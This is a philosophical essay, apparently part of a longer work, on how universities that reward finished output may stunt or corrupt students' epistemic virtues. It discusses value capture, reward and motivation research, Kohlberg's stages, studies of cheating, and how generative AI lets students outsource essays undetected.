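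MacIntyre thinks that someone willing to cheat cuts herself off from the goods of the practice, which becomes "pointless except as a device for achieving external goods". The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* extends this to students who use generative AI uncritically, since they may gain a credential but lose the training in judgement. It doesn't mainly blame universities, since they belong to a society that prizes external goods and have to distribute both internal and external goods. This seems fair, but it makes MacIntyre's account harder to use against any particular university. He explains why there is pressure to pursue external goods, but how that pressure changes what a student like Ruth cares about is a question for psychology as much as philosophy.

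### When a score replaces a value

One possible answer comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose relative toured Europe with friends who wore Fitbits. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

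In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) defines value capture as what happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simplified, often numerical version of them, and lets that version, unmodified, dominate her reasoning. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that "the simplified version takes over." People can agree to value capture, and Nguyen doesn't think it is always wrong. Simple values are motivating and easy to explain to others. The drawback is that the person no longer adjusts her values in light of her own experience. Nguyen found rock climbing miserable when he tried to climb ever harder routes, and came to love it when he looked for elegant ones instead.

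His main evidence comes from American law schools. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, applicants used to read about schools' missions, visit and talk to people, which made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, most applicants chose by the ranking. Many schools had pursued distinctive missions, such as serving local minority communities, but the ranking formula did not count these missions. A school that kept to its mission dropped in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually gave in.

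Nguyen separates these two effects. The schools may have changed only their behaviour, because the ranking punished them for doing otherwise, but he thinks the applicants changed what they wanted. The claim about applicants is harder to establish. Espeland and Sauder studied what applicants wrote to one another online, but employers also look at rankings, so an applicant who talks about nothing else may simply want a good job. A score that carries no reward is a better test. Nguyen mentions the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its makers warned at length that it was a gross oversimplification, and nothing concrete depended on a country's rank. Governments still became very keen to move up it, though they may have wanted the prestige.

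Williams (2022), in *Do Grades Make Our Lives Worse?*, applies the idea to grade point averages, which admissions offices can read at a glance and students can learn to maximise. Grades may also fail to measure learning, the simple thing they seem to measure. In a conversation with the writer Yascha Mounk, Nguyen recalled telling a class that he could raise his students' grades by making the test easier. One student replied that the class had started out worried that the university's metrics missed subtle things like virtue and community, and now it turned out that they missed learning too.

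A student can use marks without being captured by them. Suppose Ruth aims for a 65 this term because it keeps her working, and asks herself at Christmas whether she understands more history than she did in September. Nguyen would say the mark is a proxy under her control, since she can drop it if it stops serving her. He would worry more if she sincerely said she loved history but judged each essay by its mark. He calls this "application capture", where her stated values are intact but no longer guide what she does.

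This second Ruth does not obviously have a vice. On Battaly's Aristotelian account, vice involves a false idea of what is good, and Ruth's idea, as she would state it, is true. Kidd describes an outcome worse than edification but better than corruption, which he calls akrasia, or weakness of will. An akratic student knows what good thinking involves but doesn't act on it. Ruth's answers to a survey on whether students value learning would reveal no problem.

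### Do rewards crowd out interest?

Michael Sandel worries that zeal for grading and testing will "erode, or crowd out, or corrupt" the love of reading. This suggests another mechanism, in which rewarding people for an activity weakens their interest in it. Psychologists have studied this in experiments since about 1971. In a well-known early experiment, children who had received a "Good Player Award" for drawing later spent less time drawing than children who had not.

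Experimenters usually reward one group for doing an enjoyable task and give another group nothing. They then stop the reward and measure how much each group continues the task when free to do something else. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan, pooled 128 such studies. It reported the results as *d*, the difference in average motivation between rewarded and unrewarded participants, measured in standard deviations. A negative *d* means that the reward reduced motivation.

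| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on free choice (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Work on the task | −0.40 |
| Finish the task | −0.36 |
| Reach a standard of performance | −0.28 |

If free-choice scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.28 would put the average rewarded participant at about the 39th percentile of the unrewarded group. That drop is modest for one person but could matter across a school system. The effects on self-reported interest were smaller, at −0.15 when people were rewarded for working on the task and −0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing it. Positive feedback, such as praise, raised motivation.

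Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, explain the pattern with a theory that Deci and Ryan proposed in 1980. In that theory, people need to feel competent and to feel that they direct their own actions. A reward can support someone's interest by showing her that she did well, but it can also weaken that interest by making her feel that she is acting for the reward. Rewards for performance do both, so the theory predicts that they will do more harm when the level of reward implies that the performance was less than excellent, or when the person giving it is controlling. A mark is a reward for performance, and Ruth learns from a 65 that she did well but not brilliantly.

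Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their 1994 meta-analysis of roughly 100 studies found little harm from rewards, and they wrote that teachers "have no reason to resist implementing incentive systems in the classroom". After three critical commentaries, Cameron and Pierce (1996) replied in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* that the only negative effect arises under restricted, easily avoided conditions. They added that protests do not alter results and that critics who disagreed should reanalyse the data.

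The 1999 meta-analysis was that reanalysis. Deci and colleagues accused Cameron and Pierce of:

- mixing boring tasks with interesting ones, although a reward cannot undermine an interest that people never had;
- including measurements taken while the reward was still on offer, when people might be working for it;
- choosing unsuitable control groups, sometimes when better ones were available;
- discarding about 20% of the effects as outliers, against about 4% in the new analysis.

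Cameron's group then produced another meta-analysis. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that the new analysis seemed to have the same types of errors.

Deci's side has the stronger case on method, at least on whether rewards damage an interest people already have. But the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cameron and Pierce accepted that a tangible reward can do harm if people expect it and get it just for taking part. They denied that rewards for doing well are harmful, and marks are rewards of that sort. This part of the dispute matters most for education, and it is also where Deci's team found the smallest of its three effects.

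Researchers still disagree about how rewards affect interest. *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, from 2022, describes experiments by Kaitlin Woolley and colleagues in which an immediate reward increased people's interest, compared with a delayed reward or none. *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning*, from the same year, raises the question of how well the drawing result generalises and replicates. The AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column for American teachers, puts the truth "in the middle". Others treat the 1999 figures as settled, including *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects*, a 2026 guide for medical educators, which quotes them in a warning about grades.

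These experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of school marks than they seem. Most used small prizes or payments for short tasks and measured what people did soon afterwards, whereas Ruth has received marks for a dozen years, as has nearly everyone she could be compared with. The findings also concern tasks that people enjoy. If Ruth already found the Corn Laws dull, the experiments give no reason to think the mark reduced her interest, and it may have got her to start reading about them.

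Institutions may rely on rewards more than the evidence warrants. *People underestimate their capability to motivate themselves without performance-based extrinsic incentives* reports several experiments in which participants expected a reward to increase motivation substantially. The actual increase was much smaller, and in some cases motivation fell slightly. A university whose staff make the same mistake will probably keep awarding marks for things students would have done without them.

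### When useful aims do harm

None of this shows that wanting education to be useful is enough to damage anyone. Someone who takes driving lessons only to get a licence has an entirely practical aim, and the licence is an external good. But an examiner sits beside her in the car, so she can get the licence only by learning to drive. She may never come to enjoy driving, and nobody would call her corrupted for that. Ruth's case is different because her marker sees only the essay. She can get the mark without learning the history, so the mark rewards the appearance of learning.

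Useful aims can sometimes favour the truth too. A firm that hires an engineer wants bridges that stay up, so it has good reason to dislike a degree that teaches students only to look competent. Cooper is right that usefulness doesn't guarantee truthfulness, but the performative targets he describes seem to be the greater threat, since a university can meet a target for pass rates without teaching students anything.

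Usefulness can also do harm by pushing out other aims. Forstenzer quotes the Robbins Report of 1963, which shaped the expansion of British universities and gave higher education four aims: teaching skills, developing the general powers of the mind, advancing learning, and passing on a common culture and standards of citizenship. The report said that most students would not be there if their studies had no bearing on their careers, and that it is "a mistake to suppose that there is anything discreditable in this". Forstenzer objects that the TEF ranks the skills that lead to employment above the other aims. A university can list all four aims in its prospectus and still neglect three of them if its funding depends on the other, much as the law schools let go of missions they had sincerely held.

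Displacement can also happen inside a learner, and the reward experiments complicate the driving example because they suggest that even an honest test might weaken someone's interest in what it tests. This hardly matters for driving, but it matters more for history because, on MacIntyre's view, a good part of what the subject offers goes only to people who care about doing it well. A critic could therefore accept that a rigorous oral exam would stop Ruth from faking an essay and still worry about its effect on her curiosity. How much to worry depends on whether rewards for performance reduce interest, which is disputed, and on whether a small drop in how long people play with a puzzle is good evidence about a three-year degree.

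A strict follower of Oakeshott might answer that a degree taken partly to get a job has already lost its character. But if Robbins was right about why students go to university, nearly all of them would be corrupted, as would their parents' generation, and "corrupted" would no longer describe anything a university could make better or worse.

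## How habits of knowing are formed, and how their growth can stall

Ruth probably learned to read because adults sat her down, praised her when she got the words right and perhaps promised her a treat. Her liking for books came later, if at all. Most learners start by working for rewards like these, so wanting the mark can't by itself be a sign of damage. A critic who talks of corruption therefore needs to explain how people come to work for their own reasons rather than other people's, and what might stop that from happening.

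### Becoming good by practising

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people become just by doing just things and brave by doing brave things, much as they learn to build by building and to play the lyre by playing it. But playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, and someone who builds badly for years becomes a bad builder.

This seems circular, because a person would apparently have to be just already to do just things. Aristotle replies that someone can do the right thing without doing it as a good person would. A child may say something grammatical by luck, or because an adult prompts her, but she has mastered grammar only when the sentence comes from her own knowledge. Likewise, to act virtuously people must know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. A girl who shares her toys because her father makes her does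 not yet meet these conditions, but she comes to meet them by sharing often.

Aristotle thought that virtues of character come from practice and intellectual virtues mainly from teaching. Zagzebski and other responsibilists treat traits such as curiosity and diligence as much more like moral virtues, so they can apply his account of practice to them. This seems right for diligence, which people don't learn from lectures.

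Kidd and colleagues assume a similar process. People start with malleable dispositions to assess, question and reflect, which can grow stronger and steadier until they count as virtues or vices. Many dispositions never develop that far, so a person's character may consist only partly of virtues and vices. Virtues can also weaken if an environment puts people at a disadvantage for exercising them, because people then exercise them less. Kidd and colleagues call this "dishabituation".

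On this account, a student who spends a week in the library only for the mark still benefits, because he is practising reading closely and comparing sources, even if he doesn't yet do these things for the right reasons. Ruth's chatbot essay is more like the prompted sentence, though a prompted child at least says the words herself.

### The child who plays chess for sweets

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants sweets. He offers the child 50 cents' worth for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and promises to play so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but while sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually come to care about what chess itself offers, such as its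 particular kind of analytical skill. If the child cheats after that, he or she will be "defeating not me, but himself or herself".

A child who starts playing chess for sweets has not yet had a chance to love the game, and the sweets do her good by getting her to the board. Nobody would call her corrupted at this point. The experiments on rewards and interest don't count against giving her sweets, because they concern interest that people already have.

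But the sweets work only because MacIntyre, like a driving examiner, is there to see how the child does. If she could earn them by posting him a scoresheet of a game she said she had played, she could collect them for years without learning any chess. This would be a bad result even if she acquired no new vice, because she would never have changed. By Kidd's 2019 definitions, the scheme would corrupt her passively if it merely failed to encourage an interest in chess, and actively if it rewarded her for making games up.

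MacIntyre only hopes that the child's reasons will change, and offers no evidence of how often they do. Many people who practised the piano for pocket money presumably stopped when they were no longer paid.

### Kohlberg and the fair exchange

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had a more detailed theory of how people's reasons change. In the 1950s he began putting moral dilemmas to boys in and around Chicago. The best known concerns a man called Heinz, who could save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Kohlberg was less interested in whether the boys thought Heinz should steal it than in the reasons they gave, which he eventually sorted into six stages:

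1. Obey, to avoid punishment.
2. Pursue your own interests, and make fair exchanges with others who are pursuing theirs.
3. Be a good person in the eyes of those close to you.
4. Keep the law and do your duty, so that society holds together.
5. Respect people's rights and the agreements a society rests on, even if that means changing the law.
6. Follow universal principles of justice.

A boy at stage 2 might say that Heinz should steal the drug if he wants his wife to live, but needn't bother if he would rather marry someone else. His idea of fairness is that each side should get what it bargained for. A student could think about essays the same way. The university wants 2,000 words on the Corn Laws and Ruth wants a 65, and if both get what they asked for, someone reasoning at stage 2 would find it hard to see who has lost anything.

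Kohlberg thought that people move to a higher stage when they meet conflicts that their present reasoning can't settle, and when they have to see things from other people's point of view. An institution that rewards outputs rarely creates such a conflict. The student hands in work and receives marks each term, and nobody complains, so she has no reason to look for a better way of thinking about the exchange. A seminar would be different if her classmates needed her to have read the book, because trading work for marks doesn't help them.

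This parallel is not an established claim. Kidd and Battaly build their accounts on theories of virtue and vice rather than on Kohlberg, who studied reasoning about justice, not inquiry. In his theory, people move through the stages in order and don't slide back, so it can describe a student who stops growing but not one who starts out curious and becomes bored. In 1969, however, Kohlberg and Richard Kramer reported that about a fifth of the students they had followed into college had dropped back to something like stage 2 and recovered by their mid-twenties. Kohlberg later decided that these students were in transition between stages, and revised his scoring.

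Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg had built his theory of moral development on interviews with boys and undervalued moral thinking that centres on care, though later reviews found few differences between men's and women's scores. John Snarey's 1985 review of studies in 27 countries found the lower stages nearly everywhere but little sign of stage 5 in traditional village societies, which suggests that the upper stages may partly reflect the outlook of educated city-dwellers. Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and find reasons afterwards. If so, Kohlberg's interviews recorded how people justified their verdicts more than what caused them.

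The most important criticism for education comes from Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton. They argued in 2005 that people move between stages depending on the situation, and often reason at a lower stage about business deals than about the Heinz dilemma. If so, Ruth might treat her essays as a trade but not her friendships. "Stuck at stage 2" would then be a poor description of her, but a fair description of how her university had taught her to think about essays.

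### Classrooms that stress grades and classrooms that stress mastery

Research on cheating tests a similar idea without relying on stages. Psychologists distinguish a student's mastery goals (to understand or improve) from her performance goals (to look able or do better than others). They call a classroom's emphasis on either one its goal structure. Murdock and Anderman (2006), in *Motivational Perspectives on Student Cheating*, reviewed the evidence and proposed that a student tempted to cheat considers her purpose, whether she can do the task honestly, and what she might lose by cheating.

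Older studies mostly agree that cheating is related to students' reasons for studying. In one, cheating was almost 40% more common among students who saw their education mainly as a means to something else, such as a better job, than among those who said they were studying for personal development. In another, American middle-school pupils who admitted cheating in a class had weaker mastery goals than the others and cared more about external rewards.

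The classroom also seems to matter. Eric Anderman and Carol Midgley followed pupils from middle-school maths into high school. Those who moved from a class they saw as fairly mastery-oriented to one that stressed performance reported more cheating afterwards, and those who moved the other way reported less. At an elite private college, Augustus Jordan asked students how often they did any of 17 kinds of cheating in each of their courses. Most of those who cheated did so in only some of their courses. In the courses where they behaved honestly, their goals did not differ significantly from those of students who never cheated.

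Nearly all of this evidence depends on what students say about their cheating and their teachers, and students who have cheated have a motive to describe the class as obsessed with grades. Tamera Murdock, Angela Miller and Anderman checked for this by reanalysing two earlier data sets, comparing each student's view of the class with the class average. Cheating rates differed between classrooms, and students who personally saw their class as focused on performance cheated more. But the class average did not predict cheating, and it probably should have if the teacher's emphasis was causing the cheating.

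Bad teaching may also explain part of the pattern. When researchers asked students to judge imaginary classrooms, the students thought cheating more likely, and easier to justify, if the teacher stressed performance or was incompetent. In real schools, incompetent teaching and an emphasis on performance can occur together.

*Elucidating the Associations Between Achievement Goals and Academic Dishonesty* (Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, 2023) later pooled many more studies, 33 in all, with 19,787 participants. The correlations below can range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that students who held the goal more strongly tended to cheat less.

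| What the student aims at | Average correlation with cheating | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and improving | −0.17 | 24 |
| Looking able or beating others | 0.03 | 20 |
| Not looking incompetent | 0.06 | 14 |
| Getting by with little effort | 0.19 | 3 |

The figures for looking able and for not looking incompetent are too close to zero to distinguish from no relation. A correlation of −0.17 is reliable but small, and accounts for about 3% of the variation in cheating. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values*, found similar correlations in 80 studies from 27 countries, −0.16 for wanting to learn and 0.09 for wanting to perform. The strength of both relations varied with a country's cultural values, so findings from American classrooms may not hold elsewhere.

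These figures don't quite capture a student like Ruth, who wants the mark and doesn't much care whether she looks clever. Fritz and colleagues left out studies of students who were after good grades, because wanting a grade is not the same as wanting to seem competent. *Goals, norms, attitudes and self-efficacy as predictors of academic dishonesty* describes the link between cheating and a focus on outcomes like grades as amply established, which makes the older studies more relevant to her than the near-zero averages. She may also resemble the effort-avoiders, but there were only three studies of them. Just 22 of the 163 correlations in the 2023 analysis concerned the goals of teachers or classrooms, so it offers much more evidence about students' own goals than about how institutions affect them.

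*The Effect of Performance Goals and Evaluation Standard on Cheating* (Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rewarding outputs. German university students took what they believed was a trial version of an aptitude test. The researchers told some students that only good results would count, and told the others that their method would count and had them write it down. The test included anagrams with no solution, so claiming to have solved one was a lie. It also included general-knowledge questions so obscure that a right answer suggested the student had looked it up.

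In the laboratory, with 238 students, judging by results raised the odds of lying about an anagram by 78%, though the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a tripling. It made no clear difference to the knowledge questions. Online, with 253 students, judging by results roughly doubled the odds of a suspicious right answer to a knowledge question but had no effect on the anagrams. The researchers also urged half the students to make a good impression, with no consistent effect. Rewarding only the output may well encourage cheating, but we can't predict from these experiments where it would do so. Having to explain one's method also makes cheating more work, which could account for the difference without any change in what students cared about.

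Goals may affect what students practise even when nobody cheats. *Competitive students use ChatGPT to memorize trivia instead of actually learning* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment by Laura Schmidt, Niklas Obergassel and Julian Roelle in which 104 university students spent 20 minutes learning four ideas from social psychology with ChatGPT. The researchers told one group to aim for deep understanding and the other to outdo the other participants. The competitive group asked for more names and dates, which can sound impressive, and gave worse definitions and explanations in the test. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they applied the ideas to new cases or in how much they enjoyed the session. Aristotle would recognise the worry that a student who always learned this way would get a lot of practice in sounding informed, but 20 minutes is too short to show a habit forming.

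Students' goals can also change during a single course. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) cites research in which computing students began with fairly strong mastery goals that weakened over the semester. Their performance goals weakened as well, so they don't seem to have started caring about marks instead of learning, and may just have been tired.

### Knowing better and not doing it

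The students Kidd calls akratic have learned what good inquiry is but haven't become committed to doing it. Aristotle, from whom the word comes, compared an akratic person to a city that has good laws and doesn't apply them, and a vicious person to a city that applies bad ones. He also thought akrasia was easier to cure, because akratic people tend to regret what they do and thoroughly vicious people don't. This is a good reason for Kidd to rank akrasia above corruption. An akratic student might be glad of a supervised exam, much as someone trying to give up smoking might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. A student who had stopped caring about history would see the exam only as an obstacle. Some students do seem to want this kind of help. Murdock and Anderman mention a nationwide survey in which undergraduates' leading suggestions for reducing cheating included putting learning ahead of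 grades.

Akrasia also seems to describe some students well in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a study of engineering students learning to program. Some students described effort as central to their identity and restricted their use of AI. Others seemed genuinely interested in learning when they spoke about it, but in practice concentrated on grades and finishing the work. Even students who described a growing dependence on AI gave reasons for valuing learning.

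The study suggests that these students had both mastery and performance goals, and that the performance goals pulled them towards the quicker route. Taking that route isn't necessarily weakness of will (akrasia), which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A student with two deadlines and a part-time job may judge, on reflection, that tonight she should just get the program working. To tell the two cases apart, an interviewer would have to ask what the student thought she ought to do that evening, and not only whether she valued learning.

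### Vice without blame

Kidd and colleagues think people move too quickly from naming a vice to blaming the person who has it. In their view, this is why saying that a student has a vice can sound like an unfair accusation when her surroundings have kept her from growing or made her worse. The dogmatist from the poor schools in their example is just as dogmatic as the one who had every advantage, but blame also depends on how someone came to think as he does and what chance he had of avoiding it.

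Aristotle was less forgiving, comparing a vicious person to someone who has thrown a stone and can't call it back, though it was up to him whether to throw it. The comparison suits the advantaged dogmatist much better than the disadvantaged one, who hardly had a choice. It also doesn't settle what people are responsible for once they have the vice. Cassam distinguishes responsibility for acquiring a vice from responsibility for revising it, and someone could have the second without the first. If the disadvantaged dogmatist later moves to a city with good libraries and friends who argue with him, and ignores both, his upbringing excuses him less each year. It still excuses him somewhat, because dogmatism tends to stop people from noticing that they are dogmatic.

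An ordinary university is closer to that city than to a repressive state. Kidd and colleagues accept that all but the most corrupting environments contain some conditions that build people up. Ruth, for example, has a library, a tutor with office hours and probably a friend or two interested in Robert Peel. So if she has become indifferent to history, the way her university awards marks could only partly excuse her.

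She might also be to blame for an act without being to blame for the trait behind it. If her university bans chatbots and she submits the essay as her own, she knows that she is deceiving her marker, even if years of working for marks have weakened her curiosity. The university could reasonably penalise her for the deception, but it would have much less standing to blame her for her lack of interest in the Corn Laws.

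## The argument that AI-supplied answers make the corruption worse

Universities rewarded finished essays long before a chatbot could write one. A student who wanted the mark without the work could copy from a friend, or pay an essay mill, which is a company that sells essays to students. Anyone who thinks AI has made matters worse therefore has to explain what changed, and how the change gets from Ruth's essay into Ruth's character. The writers who have tried to explain it disagree about who is to blame, but most of them rely on some version of the following argument:

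1. Schools and universities mostly reward finished work, and mostly don't watch students produce it.
2. AI now produces that kind of work in minutes and for almost nothing, and markers seldom notice.
3. Students tend to take the cheaper route to a reward.
4. So many students will outsource the work, meaning that they have AI do all of it, and skip the thinking it was supposed to make them do.
5. Epistemic virtues grow only when people exercise them.
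6. So these students' virtues will not grow.
7. Outsourcing is also a habit, and as it settles in, so do epistemic vices.
8. So AI makes institutions that reward finished work more corrupting than they were.

Four of these are empirical claims: that institutions reward finished work (1), that AI supplies it with little effort from the student (2), that students take the easier route (3) and that outsourcing produces vices (7). The claim that virtues need exercise (5) is partly a matter of definition, since nobody would call a person diligent who had never worked hard at anything. But the word "only" in (5) makes it partly empirical too, because people might pick up some carefulness from watching a careful teacher. The other three are inferences.

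The argument fails without the claim about vices (7), because a lack of practice doesn't necessarily give a student a new vice. A student who skips every essay may simply stay as incurious as she was at eighteen. That would waste her degree, but it would be at most what Kidd calls passive corruption. To show more than that, a critic needs a reason to think that outsourcing makes people worse.

### Essays that a machine could write

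Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, explain why AI could take over student work so easily. Before a machine can do a skilled person's job, they argue, someone usually has to make the job more mechanical by standardising it, splitting it into small tasks and expecting less of the result. They think governments and universities have done this to education over several decades. Classes grew, funding per student fell, and staff in insecure jobs had to teach subjects outside their expertise. Most students came to write essays that stitch other people's claims together, reworded just enough to avoid accusations of plagiarism. Markers came to treat good prose as a sign of understanding, and seldom told students that their conclusions were false.

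Sparrow and Flenady cite studies for larger classes and insecure jobs, but not for their description of what most students write. If that description is even partly accurate, a chatbot could have passed a history course without being good at history. They add that students who treat learning as a means to an end are responding understandably to these changes, and that this is "not a moral failing".

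The best evidence that AI can supply the rewarded work comes from the University of Reading. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) set up accounts for 33 invented students and submitted answers to take-home exams in five psychology modules. GPT-4 wrote all 63 submissions, and the researchers did not edit the wording. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions and gave them marks about half a grade boundary higher on average than the 1,134 submissions from real students.

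The study covered one department at one university, and some of the real students may have used AI as well. The exams lasted between two and a half and eight hours, so the result may not apply to an essay that students have a week to write. Students can now use chatbots far stronger than GPT-4, although some markers have probably become more alert. Still, the researchers used AI in about the most detectable way they could, and it went undetected nearly every time. Essay mills offered something similar, but they charged for it, and buying from one was a deliberate choice. A student who starts by asking a chatbot to explain the Corn Laws can end up with a finished essay without deciding to cheat.

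In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and Its Educational Implications for Cultivating Intellectual Virtues*, Safonov (2025) imagines an extreme case in which a professor who is short of time has AI set the essay questions, the students have AI write the essays, and the professor has AI mark them. Everyone gets a good grade and the course achieves its stated outcomes, but neither the professor nor the students have more than a vague idea what the essays were about. Safonov doesn't blame AI for this. He thinks universities had already come to treat completing a task as the same thing as acquiring a skill, and that AI has only made the mistake obvious.

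A defender of professor P could say that the students did learn how to get good work out of AI, much as an earlier generation learned to use a word processor. Safonov replies that nobody can hand an essay over to a word processor, and that writing a prompt is more like asking a friend or paying a professional to do the essay, which a university would be more likely to call fraud than to teach. This is a good reply if students outsource the whole essay. It is weaker against a student who directs the AI closely and argues with its drafts, since editors and managers make a living by directing other people's work, though most editors learned to write first.

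### What the student doesn't practise

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models a student who gains knowledge both by researching a topic and by writing about it, and whose essay's quality reflects what she has learned. She may value the knowledge, the quality of the essay or both. Without AI, even a student who cares only about the mark has to learn something to get it. The model distinguishes AI that helps her understand the material from AI that writes the essay for her. Only the second kind lets her submit a good essay without gaining the knowledge, so the argument about corruption needs to be about that kind.

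Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, models the effect on a whole course. A student faces a series of tasks and can either work on each one, which takes effort and builds skill, or delegate it to AI, which takes no effort and builds no skill. He cares about the output but not about his future skill. The teacher cares only about his skill and can only choose the tasks. Without the temptation of AI, she would begin with tasks that reward effort, such as applying a given rule to a set of problems, and move gradually towards tasks that reward knowing which method to use. Once AI is good enough to tempt the student, she has to make the early tasks less dependent on effort so that he will do them himself. He learns less than he would have without AI, however well she designs the course.

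In a version of the model where AI can also assist a student who is working, better AI makes highly skilled students learn faster, because they use it to get more out of their effort, and less skilled students learn slower, because they use it to avoid effort. If this happens in real courses, it would mostly harm the students who most need practice, and a survey that averaged over all students might miss the harm. But Davies assumes that the student doesn't care about becoming skilled, so the model shows only what follows if students take the easier route. It also concerns skill rather than character. Experiments on whether students who use AI end up knowing less have given mixed results.

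The claim that virtues grow through exercise is old, and Pritchard applied it to classroom technology in 2015. But it is unclear whether the exercise that students now skip was building any virtues. Richardson (2026), in *Invoking AI's harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities*, argues that people who want to get rid of AI because it harms students' analytical skills are ignoring how badly universities have done at developing complex reasoning. This objection is especially strong against Sparrow and Flenady. If most essays were already a pastiche of other people's claims, a student who outsources one loses practice in pastiche, and it is hard to see why that should matter.

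The worse universities were at teaching people to think, the less AI can have taken away. The best reply is probably that even a mediocre essay makes a student practise reading and comparing sources. But if so, the old essay had some value, and someone who blames both the essay and the chatbot that replaced it can't make the strongest case against both.

### One busy week

The argument depends on a passing temptation becoming a lasting trait, and some arithmetic shows how that might happen. Suppose Ruth has another essay to write. The numbers here are invented, although the chance of detection and the higher mark for AI are close to what Scarfe and colleagues found. Writing the essay unaided takes 12 hours and earns 62. Outsourcing it to AI takes one hour and earns 66, but there is a 6% chance that the marker detects this and gives her zero. The outsourced essay is therefore worth 0.94 ×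 66 = 62.04 on average.

Now let an hour of her time be worth *h* marks to her, and let understanding the topic, which she gets only by writing the essay herself, be worth *U* marks. Writing is then worth 62 + *U* − 12*h* to her, and outsourcing is worth 62.04 − *h*. She writes the essay only if

*U* > 11*h* + 0.04.

In an ordinary week, a student values an hour of her time at one mark and understanding the material at 12, so she writes her essay herself. In a week with two other deadlines and a job interview, she values an hour at 1.2 marks, so she outsources the essay. Whether she goes back to writing her own essays when life returns to normal depends on how that week affected her.

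| Ruth's situation | *h* | *U* | *U* must exceed | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 1 | 12 | 11.04 | Writes |
| The busy week | 1.2 | 12 | 13.24 | Outsources |
| Back to normal, and she cares as much as before | 1 | 12 | 11.04 | Writes |
| Back to normal, but she cares a tenth less | 1 | 10.8 | 11.04 | Outsources |
| Back to normal and she cares as much, but the essay now takes her 13 hours | 1 | 12 | 12.04 | Outsources |

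A student might have AI write her essay during a busy week. If she goes back to writing when she has time again, she was only responding to incentives and her values haven't changed. If outsourcing has made her value understanding less, she keeps doing it even when she has time, which is a small case of epistemic corruption. She may have told herself that the essay didn't matter and come to believe it, or noticed that she got a good mark and nothing bad happened. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the work she handed in that week.

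This result depends on Ruth starting near the borderline. A student who valued understanding at 20 would have written the essay even in the busy week, and one who valued it at 5 would have been outsourcing all along. If outsourcing once always lowers *U* by a tenth, the students who get stuck are those who began between about 11.04 and 12.27. If corruption works like this, it mostly affects students who care about their subject only a little more than they need to in order to keep writing their own essays. They may not stay stuck. Ruth would start writing again in any week when an hour was worth less than about 0.98 marks, and she might then recover her interest.

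Raising the chance of detection from 6% to 8% could have prevented all this, because she would have written the essay even in the busy week. If the change came after her interest had fallen, she would write again in an ordinary week but go back to outsourcing in the next busy one. Better detection could then correct her behaviour for a while without changing what she cares about.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of trap. Ruth values understanding as much as ever, but she is out of practice, and one extra hour is enough to keep her outsourcing. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies this kind of trap in a simulated population. People who work alone earn according to their skill, which grows with practice up to a maximum of 1. People who work with AI all earn the same amount, and their skill fades. Occasionally, each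 person looks at someone else and is more likely to copy that person's choice if it pays better.

Lambiotte starts with a population in which few people use AI and AI work pays 0.6, compared with 1 for an expert working alone. He raises the payment to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then lowers it to 0.6 again. The population went back to working without AI in all 20 runs when the good period lasted 15 units of time, but stayed with AI in every run when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, roughly four months of higher pay are enough to keep them in work that pays 60% of what they could once earn by themselves. How long the good period has to last depends on how fast skills fade, but whether a population can return at all depends on how fast people relearn. Lambiotte therefore suggests helping those who try to go back, for example with training.

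Lambiotte hasn't fitted the model to data, so the four months shouldn't be taken as a forecast. But the model does show that a student can get stuck without any change in her values, because the people in it never valued understanding in the first place. A university that found Ruth still outsourcing after an easy term would need to know whether she was out of practice or had stopped caring. Some supervised writing might help in the first case, but in the second it might feel like more paperwork.

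Times Higher Education's *AI threatens universities' ability to bolster democracy* describes a similar trap for whole institutions, in which recovery depends on abilities that people and organisations will already have lost.

### Which vices, and how they would take hold

Kidd complained that critics of technology in schools don't name the vices they have in mind. Outsourcing work to AI may encourage at least four, though the case for some is much better than for others.

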